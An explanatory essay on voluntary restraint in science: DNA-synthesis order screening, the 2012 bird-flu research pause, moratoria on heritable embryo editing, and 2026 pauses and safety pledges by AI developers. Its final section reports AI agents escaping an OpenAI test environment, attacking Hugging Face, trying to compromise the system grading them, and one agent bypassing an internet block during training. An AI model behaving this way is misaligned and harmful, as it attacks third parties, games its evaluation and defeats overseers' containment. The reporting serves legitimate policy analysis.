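A researcher who needs a gene can type its sequence into a supplier's website, pay by credit card and receive the DNA by express mail. Scientists use this DNA to study cells and to develop vaccines and medicines. In *Double-Edged DNA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010), Jonathan Tucker counted some 50 companies that made gene-length DNA. An order of that length now takes about a week to arrive, and shorter strands can arrive within 24 hours, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025).

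Some DNA sequences are dangerous because they code for a toxin or part of a virus. In 2002, scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus without starting from live virus (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Governments had relied on restricting access to dangerous microbes, which protects less if someone can order the genes instead. Some specialists thought this worry was exaggerated, because buying DNA is only the first step in a difficult process that requires laboratory skills that can't be learned from a manual.

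Screening has four basic steps:

1. Software compares the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a close match, a biologist decides whether the match is a real concern. Many are false alarms, because dangerous and harmless microbes share a lot of ordinary genes.
3. The company checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA.
4. The company fills the order, or refuses it and tells the authorities.

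In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory asked the American company Blue Heron for 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever. Blue Heron concluded that the laboratory probably wanted to develop a vaccine, and filled the order. By the time Tucker wrote, the company's reviewers had never identified a customer with malicious intent. He estimated that orders for pathogen sequences made up about 1% of the market. The companies therefore lost very few sales by screening, but they paid experts to examine orders that were nearly always innocent.

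DNA synthesis companies had several reasons to accept the expense of screening. The anthrax letters of 2001 made bioterrorism a public concern. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless virus in the vaccine, and manufacturers worried that filling an ordinary order might make them accomplices. In 2006 Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to harmonise their checks and lobby for better-designed rules. The consortium agreed on a way to report suspicious orders to the FBI, but it relied on volunteer labour and gradually became inactive.

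### The standards dispute of 2009

Five German companies had formed another group in 2007, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), and spent more than a year drafting a code of conduct. Under the code, a molecular biologist or similar expert had to assess each match the software found.

In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany, proposed screening orders without a human expert. Software would compare each order with a maintained list of worrying sequences, which would be faster and much cheaper. Critics objected that this check was less capable than what many companies already did, since it would miss any danger that nobody had thought to list. *Nature* called the disagreement a "standards war". By September the two companies had withdrawn the proposal.

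The drug companies that pressed suppliers to screen included AstraZeneca, which already required its DNA suppliers to follow screening guidelines, according to Tucker. Loke suggests that such customers cared because they are more visible than their suppliers and have to answer to consumers and regulators. Neither account shows that DNA2.0 or GENEART backed down for fear of losing a contract, and criticism from the rest of the industry may have been enough. But losing their biggest buyers would have cost them more than they would have saved on biologists' salaries.

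The IASB finalised its code on 3 November 2009 at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. GENEART and Blue Heron did not sign it, though they told Lok (*Gene-makers put forward security standards*) that their own practices differed little from the code. John Mulligan of Blue Heron said "it is hard to get competing companies to agree on anything". Both firms objected to leaving technical details to an expert group that did not answer to the companies.

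On 19 November GENEART, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies launched their own group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol was very similar to the IASB's code and also required an expert to review worrying matches. The two companies that had wanted that summer to drop human review thus promised to keep it. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* quotes GENEART's chief executive as saying that the industry's growth "depends on an impeccable safety record".

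The two groups differed more in how they worked. The IASB had drafted its code openly and planned to give companies that followed it a seal of approval. Large drug companies were unlikely to take the seal on trust, so the IASB also planned to certify suppliers every year and considered testing them with fake orders. The IGSC's founders wrote their protocol in private, and smaller companies feared they would have no say in it.

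A company must show that it can screen orders when it joins the IGSC, but the consortium does not require retesting afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). This is much weaker oversight than INPO's repeated visits to reactors. Customers can't easily check for themselves, because a gene looks the same whether or not anybody screened the order. Independent tests have found gaps in screening, and Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian think many current protocols may be inadequate (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026).

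Suppliers also have trouble warning each other. A customer turned away by one supplier may try another, so Tucker suggested a system for sharing news of refused orders. Suppliers were reluctant because they wanted to protect trade secrets and feared breaking competition law.

### How much of the market screens

The IGSC's five founding companies said they together had about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, in ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Tucker gave a slightly higher figure for the same five, while Loke attributed 80% of the market to four companies. The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, yet it still claimed approximately 80% in an undated statement on SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy* page. Either the rest of the industry has grown about as fast as the membership, or the consortium has not updated the figure.

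*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, reports that experts believe 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, which is the best recent estimate. That seems to fit the IGSC's claim, but the IGSC's claim is about capacity rather than orders, and some companies outside the consortium also screen.

The share of companies that screen is probably lower than the share of orders, because large companies take most of the orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened, but smaller ones were inconsistent. IFP's strategy *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, published in June 2026, sets a target of more than 80% of companies, which suggests that IFP thinks the industry has not yet reached that level.

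The fifth of the market that doesn't screen orders matters much more than its size suggests, because a determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Four-fifths coverage would be a good result for many other voluntary schemes. If four-fifths of airlines refuse a dangerous cargo, for example, their passengers are safer whatever the rest do.

### Why critics thought the government's guidance was weaker

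In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the government require suppliers to screen orders. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead because they worried that binding rules would impede research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage, and that the technology would change faster than regulations could. The US health department published draft guidance on 27 November 2009, eight days after the IGSC's launch.

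The draft recommended a method called Best Match. A company would compare an order with a public database of known sequences, and investigate if the closest match came from a pathogen or toxin on the government's control lists. Scientists who discussed the draft at a workshop in January 2010 pointed out that this would miss dangerous organisms that were not on the lists. At the time, officials had left the SARS virus off the lists to avoid hampering research.

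One participant predicted that companies that had argued for cheap screening would adopt the government's method, and that others would have to follow to stay competitive. The official standard could then have lowered the standard the industry had set for itself.

The health department replied to the demand for a longer list that nobody yet had objective criteria for deciding which other genes were dangerous. A National Academies study that year found that scientists could not predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease. Epstein and colleagues add that it could seem illogical to restrict the DNA of a microbe when no rule restricted the microbe itself. The final guidance, issued in October 2010, dropped a minimum length that critics had called arbitrary but kept Best Match and the same lists. Some in the industry complained that it set a lower standard than they already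 followed.

The guidance can fairly be called weaker in how it compared sequences, but it included more advice than the IGSC's protocol on how to spot a suspicious customer. According to Epstein and colleagues, the first IGSC protocol also required its extra customer checks only for organisms regulated in the United States or the European Union.

DNA synthesis companies do not seem to have shifted towards cheaper screening. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research institute, found that voluntary compliance with the guidance was pervasive. In 2017 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) issued a new protocol that went beyond the US control lists and still required human review of ambiguous matches.

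### A fixed cost and a falling price

Tucker was optimistic in 2010 because he thought DNA companies did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Screening was cheap compared with their other costs, so a company that skipped it could not undercut its rivals by much and might lose reputable customers. The argument was reasonable at the time, but it depended on the price of DNA staying well above the cost of screening an order.

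An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose screening software costs $1 per order, and one order in 20 needs $100 of an expert's time, an average of $5 per order. Screening then costs $6 per order. As synthesis becomes more efficient, the price of an order falls from $300 to $60, and the company's other costs fall in proportion.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an order | $300 | $60 |
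| Costs other than screening | $240 | $48 |
| Cost of screening | $6 | $6 |
| Profit with screening | $54 | $6 |
| Profit without screening | $60 | $12 |

The cost of screening rises from 2% of an order's price to 10%. A company that stopped screening would increase its profit by about a ninth in the earlier period and double it in the later one. In the later period, it could instead cut its price by 10% and still earn as much per order as a competitor that screens.

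JCVI warned in 2015 that screening would take up a growing share of companies' costs as DNA got cheaper, and that competition from foreign companies that might not screen would make it harder for American ones to keep screening. When the US health department asked for comments in 2020, respondents said this share had already increased markedly, mainly because screening requires expert staff.

Better software can make screening cheaper. If only one order in 100 needed an expert, screening in the example would cost $2 instead of $6. Two projects now offer free screening software, and one of them, SecureDNA, was designed to reduce false alarms and automate the whole process. DNA2.0 and GENEART were trying to solve a real problem in 2009, although their solution gave up too much.

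Restrictions on buyers can also make screening the more profitable choice. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding. In the later period, a company with 100 American orders, 75 of them from federally funded customers, would earn $600 if it screened and $1,200 if it didn't. If the government forbade those customers to buy from suppliers that don't screen, the company would keep only 25 orders by skipping the checks, and would earn $300. But a company that sells only to customers without federal funding would lose no orders and would still save $6 on each one by not screening.

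### From guidance to a condition of funding

In 2006, the advisory board recommended tying federal money to the choice of supplier, but the government took 18 years to publish such a requirement. By comparison, NIH made the Asilomar recommendations a condition of its grants in less than two years.

The first step was a revision of the 2010 guidance. Officials began it in 2018, let it stall, restarted it in 2020 and finished in October 2023. The new version was still voluntary. It covered RNA as well as DNA, and recommended that companies check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides instead of 200. It also covered dangerous genes from organisms that no government regulated, which critics had wanted in 2010, and included recommendations for manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory.

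That same month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the White House science office to create a screening framework. The office published it in April 2024 and revised it in September. From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, with stricter requirements due in October 2026. Suppliers would vouch for their own compliance. Biden had also told two agencies to develop technical standards and tests, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

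On 5 May 2025, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start, Trump signed a new executive order. He told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, strengthen enforcement and look for ways to cover research that receives no federal money. They missed the deadline by 15 months. Epstein and colleagues, writing in June 2026, thought the order had revoked the earlier requirements and left the future of screening uncertain.

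States had not filled the gap. A 2021 Maryland bill would have required suppliers to obtain certification or pay up to $1,000 a day, but its sponsors withdrew it. The state's technology council had opposed the bill, arguing for federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state laws. In 2022 California passed a narrower law that required one of its university systems to write guidance on buying from suppliers with safeguards.

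### What is in force in November 2026

No American law requires every DNA company to screen its orders. But export controls and the rules on dangerous pathogens restrict who may receive certain sequences, so a company that skips screening could break the law without knowing it.

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Officials will phase it in, and it reaches full force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main terms:

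- Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 units or more, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test both screening systems and suppliers.
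- A violation can bring immediate loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion from it. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The government has codified much of what the companies began voluntarily and added outside testing, which the IGSC never required of its members. The policy's weaknesses resemble those of the nuclear inspections. NIST's work depends on funding, and a later president can rewrite the policy, as Trump did with Biden's. The policy also does not bind private buyers or the companies that sell only to them.

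Congress is considering bills that would go further. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026. It would have the Commerce Department require gene-synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would cover everyone who sells to American customers and provide for audits and adversarial testing. A House bill, H.R. 10197, was also pending in mid-November. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

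Other governments are at different stages:

| Place | Measure | Position |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Would require screening by all sellers and makers, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Published, voluntary |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Would require screening; stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |

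DNA companies mostly support compulsory screening. In June 2026 the leaders of several American manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Many biologists in the 1970s, by contrast, were glad to have avoided a law.

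Companies that already screen have a financial reason to take this position, because they pay the $6 with or without a law, and a law would make their cheaper rivals pay it too. The companies may still be sincere, and the rule may be a good one. But large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that badly designed rules could entrench the large firms.

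An American screening law would also affect some foreign suppliers. The United States buys roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that foreign companies would screen to keep those customers. China has no national screening policy, although BGI and other large Chinese suppliers take part in the IGSC. A foreign company without American customers could keep selling unscreened DNA until its own government prohibited it.

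## Bird flu experiments and heritable genome editing: pauses by researchers and companies

DNA companies screen orders to keep dangerous sequences away from people who might misuse them. In two later disputes, everyone accepted that the people involved were genuine scientists but disagreed about whether anyone should do the work. In January 2012 influenza researchers paused some bird flu experiments for what they said would be 60 days. Since 2015 scientists and companies have asked everyone not to make babies from gene-edited embryos.

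Both efforts drew on Asilomar as a model. The flu pause had 39 known participants and an end date. The embryo moratorium has never had a fixed group of participants, and investors now fund companies that hope to go ahead with heritable editing.

### Sixty days that lasted a year

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made the virus transmissible between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve to cause a pandemic. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape, or that someone might use the published results to make a weapon.

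A US government advisory board recommended in December that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out key details. The board had no legal power over publication. Epstein (2025) adds in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the United States had no general policy at the time on research that might create pandemic viruses.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would pause research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, along with experiments on the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They said in the announcement (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012) that they wanted to explain the benefits of the research and let governments discuss it, and they insisted that they had already minimised the risk of an accident. Unlike the biologists of 1974,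 the flu researchers believed that their experiments were safe and that the public needed convincing.

Four weeks later the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 experts, including Fouchier, Kawaoka, their American funder and editors from both journals. The group favoured publishing the papers in full later and extended the pause without saying for how long, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). A WHO official hoped that "a matter of months" would be enough. The pause would now last until government authorities had clarified the safety conditions for the research.

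The advisory board reversed its position in March, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both had appeared by June. After that, the pause could still prevent an accident in one of the laboratories but could no longer keep the results secret.

By October the lead researchers wanted to restart. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka pointed out that some governments had settled their conditions for the research. Dutch advisers had found the existing precautions in Fouchier's laboratory adequate, while Canada required its highest level of containment. The three researchers thought it unreasonable to wait for every country to decide. They had a point, since waiting could have let the slowest government stop the research everywhere. But the Dutch and Canadian decisions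 also show that "clarified" conditions could differ greatly in strictness.

### Who could restart

The original 39 signatories and one more declared the pause over on 23 January 2013. Their letter, *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013), described the pause as time to explain the research and let governments review their policies. They made an exception for countries that had not yet decided on the conditions for the research, where scientists "should not restart their work" (quoted in Breindl, 2013, *Post-Discussion, Scientists End Voluntary Avian Flu Moratorium*).

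The Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume* reported that the United States, the largest funder of influenza research, was one of those countries. Japan was another. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that Fouchier expected to resume his non-NIH-funded work within weeks. Kawaoka had to wait for the American rules. Fouchier told reporters that the group had not waited for the United States because nobody knew how long it would take.

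Neither CIDRAP nor Epstein reports that anyone broke the pause during the year. The field was small, the altered viruses stayed in two laboratories and, as in 1974, publishing the results would have revealed a breach. The researchers also depended on public funders, who were watching closely.

Critics worried more about who had decided to end the pause than about compliance. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. *Nature* agreed in an editorial that such an assessment was still lacking, but said the safety measures had been better explained during the year. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, supported the research but said nobody had worked out how to share the results safely.

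WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) quotes a more favourable view, that 40 leading influenza experts seemed to think the benefits outweighed the risks. These experts knew the subject better than anyone, but many of them also wanted to do the research. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, had made this objection after the WHO meeting, arguing that society should decide how safe is safe enough because it is a question of values.

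### The government's own pause

The US health department issued its rules on 21 February 2013, less than a month after the researchers' pause ended. The department would review any proposal for federally funded research that was reasonably likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, and could refuse it even if the funding agency approved. Researchers had to meet seven criteria, which included showing that no safer method could answer their question and that the same virus could evolve naturally.

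Epstein considers the requirement about natural evolution the most important. If a virus would never arise in nature, people would need protection from it only because a laboratory had made it.

A binding funding condition thus replaced the voluntary pause, but it was narrower than the concern behind it, covering one virus at first and a second bird flu strain from August. In 2014 leading federal laboratories disclosed that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a milder flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a virus that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous, but they weakened the argument that good laboratories could be trusted with such a virus.

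On 17 October 2014 the government stopped funding research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agency heads could exempt only research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

Scientists publicly disagreed about whether such work should continue. One group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until somebody had measured the risks and benefits. Another, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that scientists could do the research safely and that its benefits were hard to predict. Both men had used their own pause to defend their experiments, and their views had not changed.

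The government held two international symposia and commissioned a risk-benefit analysis, which it received in April 2016, more than three years after *Nature* had noted the lack of one. The health department adopted a new review process in December 2017 and lifted the funding pause for its own grants. The government's pause had lasted over three years, while the researchers' pause had lasted one year.

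By Epstein's count, the department reviewed only four proposals under the new process in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of another and turned down the fourth. In a survey of biosafety professionals, however, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Several respondents may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. If neither explains the gap, most of this research was escaping review.

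A 2024 policy extended the system across the government but dropped the requirement that a virus be a credible source of a future pandemic. Its replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, goes much further. It bars federal money for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of several ways and could seriously harm society. Agencies had 180 days to write their own guidance, and an earlier suspension of such research stays in force until the new system is running. The American Society for Microbiology objects in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy will make it harder to prepare for outbreaks.

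Like all its predecessors since 2013, the policy governs only institutions that take federal money. It "strongly" encourages others to adopt equivalent oversight, and refusing may count against them if they later apply for funding. The government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take a new law. Fourteen years after the flu researchers' pause, the funding rules still leave a private American laboratory that never seeks a federal grant free to decide whether to do these experiments.

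### Edited embryos and a promise with no fixed membership

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. Most gene therapies in development alter other cells in a patient's body, so the patient's children do not inherit the changes.

In 2015 scientists from the gene-therapy industry called on researchers to hold off editing human embryos, partly because they feared a scandal would damage treatments for existing patients. That December an international summit stated that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, led the organisers.

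The academies behind the summit had no regulatory power. An article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) predicted that scientists in most or all countries would very likely accept the academies' moral authority, as scientists had accepted the restraints of 1975. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' participation seemed especially encouraging because Chinese researchers had appeared to be moving towards clinical use on their own.

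The prediction failed within three years. At a second summit in 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, Lulu and Nana. He meant to make them resistant to HIV (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Other scientists condemned him, but his punishment, three years in prison, came from the Chinese state.

A single defector can do the harm that everyone else is trying to prevent, as with unscreened DNA orders. The flu researchers knew who had joined their pause, but the summit's organisers could not have listed everyone able to edit an embryo.

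Scientists responded in 2019 by calling for a moratorium, and gene-therapy companies signed principles rejecting clinical use of heritable editing for the time being. The companies probably gave up little, because they were developing treatments for patients already born, and edited babies could only have hurt their reputations.

### The ten-year call of 2025

On 27 May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents more than 400 companies and institutions, joined the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy in calling for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* treats this as an extension of the moratorium that scientists proposed after He's announcement.

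ISCT (2025) gave three reasons: there is too little evidence that the technique is safe, too few patients would need it while other treatments are improving, and there is no worldwide agreement on the ethics. The editing tool may change the wrong part of the DNA. It may also work in some of an embryo's cells and fail in others, so a test on a few cells cannot show what happened in the rest. In June 2026 ISCT drew attention to a magazine report that base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA, had fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others.

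The statement has no legal force, and BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* reports that it is meant to guide legislatures. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) describes the penalties that the statement's supporters proposed: stronger national bans, no academic or financial rewards for people who went ahead, and limits on access to the necessary equipment and materials.

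The ten-year limit is not firm. In November the three bodies responded to news of commercial efforts with ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). They now said heritable editing should remain off-limits until there were effective rules, a compelling medical need and evidence of safety over several generations, starting with monkeys or other primates. Gathering that evidence could easily take more than ten years, and governments can't speed it up by making a decision, which was all they needed to do to meet the flu researchers' conditions in 2012.

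The supporters also have a commercial interest. The people behind the call included chief executives of biotechnology companies, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The three bodies argue that existing gene therapies make heritable editing unnecessary, and fewer people might need those therapies if heritable editing worked. A more immediate motive is probably their stated concern that a disaster with an edited child would turn the public against genetic medicine as a whole.

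### The start-ups and their reasons

Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three start-ups that reporters linked in 2025 to plans for heritable editing: Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York.

Preventive, based in San Francisco, has raised $30 million. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovene article drawing on British and American press reports, names OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, his partner Oliver Mulherin and Coinbase's chief executive Brian Armstrong among the company's backers. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company has no current plans to implant embryos. He has promised to publish its safety results, good or bad, before considering clinical trials. His promise is a voluntary limit, but a much weaker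 one than a ten-year limit, because Preventive would decide when the results were good enough.

Origin is also at an early stage. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how Origin's scientists take stem cells from embryos donated by families with life-threatening genetic disorders and test which editing tools correct a mutation safely. Tie argues that hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases such as Huntington's and cystic fibrosis, and that preventing these diseases would be better than treating each generation. Armstrong argues that correcting a few cells in an embryo is easier than treating a disease that has already progressed.

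These are serious reasons, but far fewer couples would need editing than there are people with genetic diseases. Many couples can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If one parent carries a single copy of the Huntington's mutation, each embryo has a 50% chance of not inheriting it. The chance that all of a couple's embryos are affected is 1 in 4 with two embryos and 1 in 64 with six. If both parents have cystic fibrosis, every embryo will have it, so testing cannot help. For such couples, editing might be the only way to have a healthy child who is genetically related to both parents, and a ten-year moratorium could outlast their chance to have one.

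Opponents also doubt that companies would limit editing to disease. Fyodor Urnov of the Innovative Genomics Institute accuses Preventive of working on "baby improvement". The company says it wants to correct devastating diseases, and its published aims do not support the charge. But Undark reports that about 100 people met in Berkeley in June 2025 to discuss the future of reproduction, and that some were clearly interested in making children smarter and stronger. A company under pressure to repay investors might be tempted to sell such enhancements, because that market is far larger than the one for couples who both have the same rare disease.

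### What the law already stops

Using edited embryos to start a pregnancy is illegal in the United States, in Britain, across Europe and in much of the rest of the world. A company in New York or San Francisco that refrains from implanting an edited embryo is obeying the law, so its restraint is weak evidence of the moratorium's influence. The laboratory research that both companies describe is legal, and the moratorium mainly concerns clinical use. Neither company appeared to have broken it by September 2026, when NPR reported that both were active.

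The moratorium would matter most in a country without a ban. Preventive has reportedly considered doing early research in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules are looser. The three bodies want governments to stop patients from travelling abroad for the procedure, and want funders, journals and scientific societies to deny recognition to anyone who offers it. A university researcher who depends on grants and publications would feel that pressure. A company with $30 million from private investors may care much less, although it would still need laboratory supplies, fertility doctors and parents willing to take part.

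## AI developers: the pauses and pledges of 2026

The companies that train the most capable AI models have investors to satisfy, as the gene-editing start-ups do, but they already have products on sale. No American federal law stops them from training a more powerful model as soon as they can. Even so, in 2026 OpenAI paused training after its software attacked another company, and Anthropic delayed its next model. Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay. Both companies and four others also signed a safety accord with President Trump.

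### A dropped promise and an accident

Anthropic had made a more ambitious promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy committed the company to test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and not to release a model it found too risky until it had adequate safeguards. Other developers then wrote similar policies.

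Anthropic changed its policy more than once. It had promised to define each level of safeguards by the time it reached the level below, but in May 2025 it released a model under the third level without having defined the fourth as fully as promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 version of the policy "outdated". In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy again and dropped its promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

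In July, according to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to compromise the system grading them.

OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The pause, which OpenAI disclosed in August, lasted two weeks, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). On 20 September another agent got round a block on internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after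 agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that eight days later OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns.

These pauses are weak evidence that developers will hold back before something goes wrong. OpenAI gave up valuable time in a close race, but a company that cannot contain its software during a test has practical reasons to stop and repair it.

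### The September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) criticised him for not explaining this forecast. The second reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which he thought could advance faster than people's ability to control the results.

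He had not supported the 2023 calls for a pause, because he thought the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believed that an extra year or two of such work would greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside every developer, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. None of the three agreed to a date or a rate of progress.

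### The White House accord

Seventeen days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whom Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists. The accord is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of it. Each company agreed to:

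- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator check it as well;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord sets a safety standard but does not oblige anyone to slow down, and it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method.

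Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. That phrase describes INPO, the reactor operators' inspectorate, better than the accord. INPO's evaluators come from other operators, while under the accord each company hires its own auditor and reports to its own board.

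On 3 December officials met the companies again, and the White House announced some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives them:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter |
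| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

The deadlines make compliance with the accord easier to check, because a company that cannot name an auditor on 1 January will have missed one. It is less clear what the minimum standards will contain, or whether all six companies will have to meet the same ones. The accord has no penalty for missing a deadline, but the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

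### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic went further on 30 November with a six-week delay that moved pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on the delay from Amodei's second essay.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, put off the full use of one inside the company, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Amodei said the delay had let Anthropic move staff to security work, who found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

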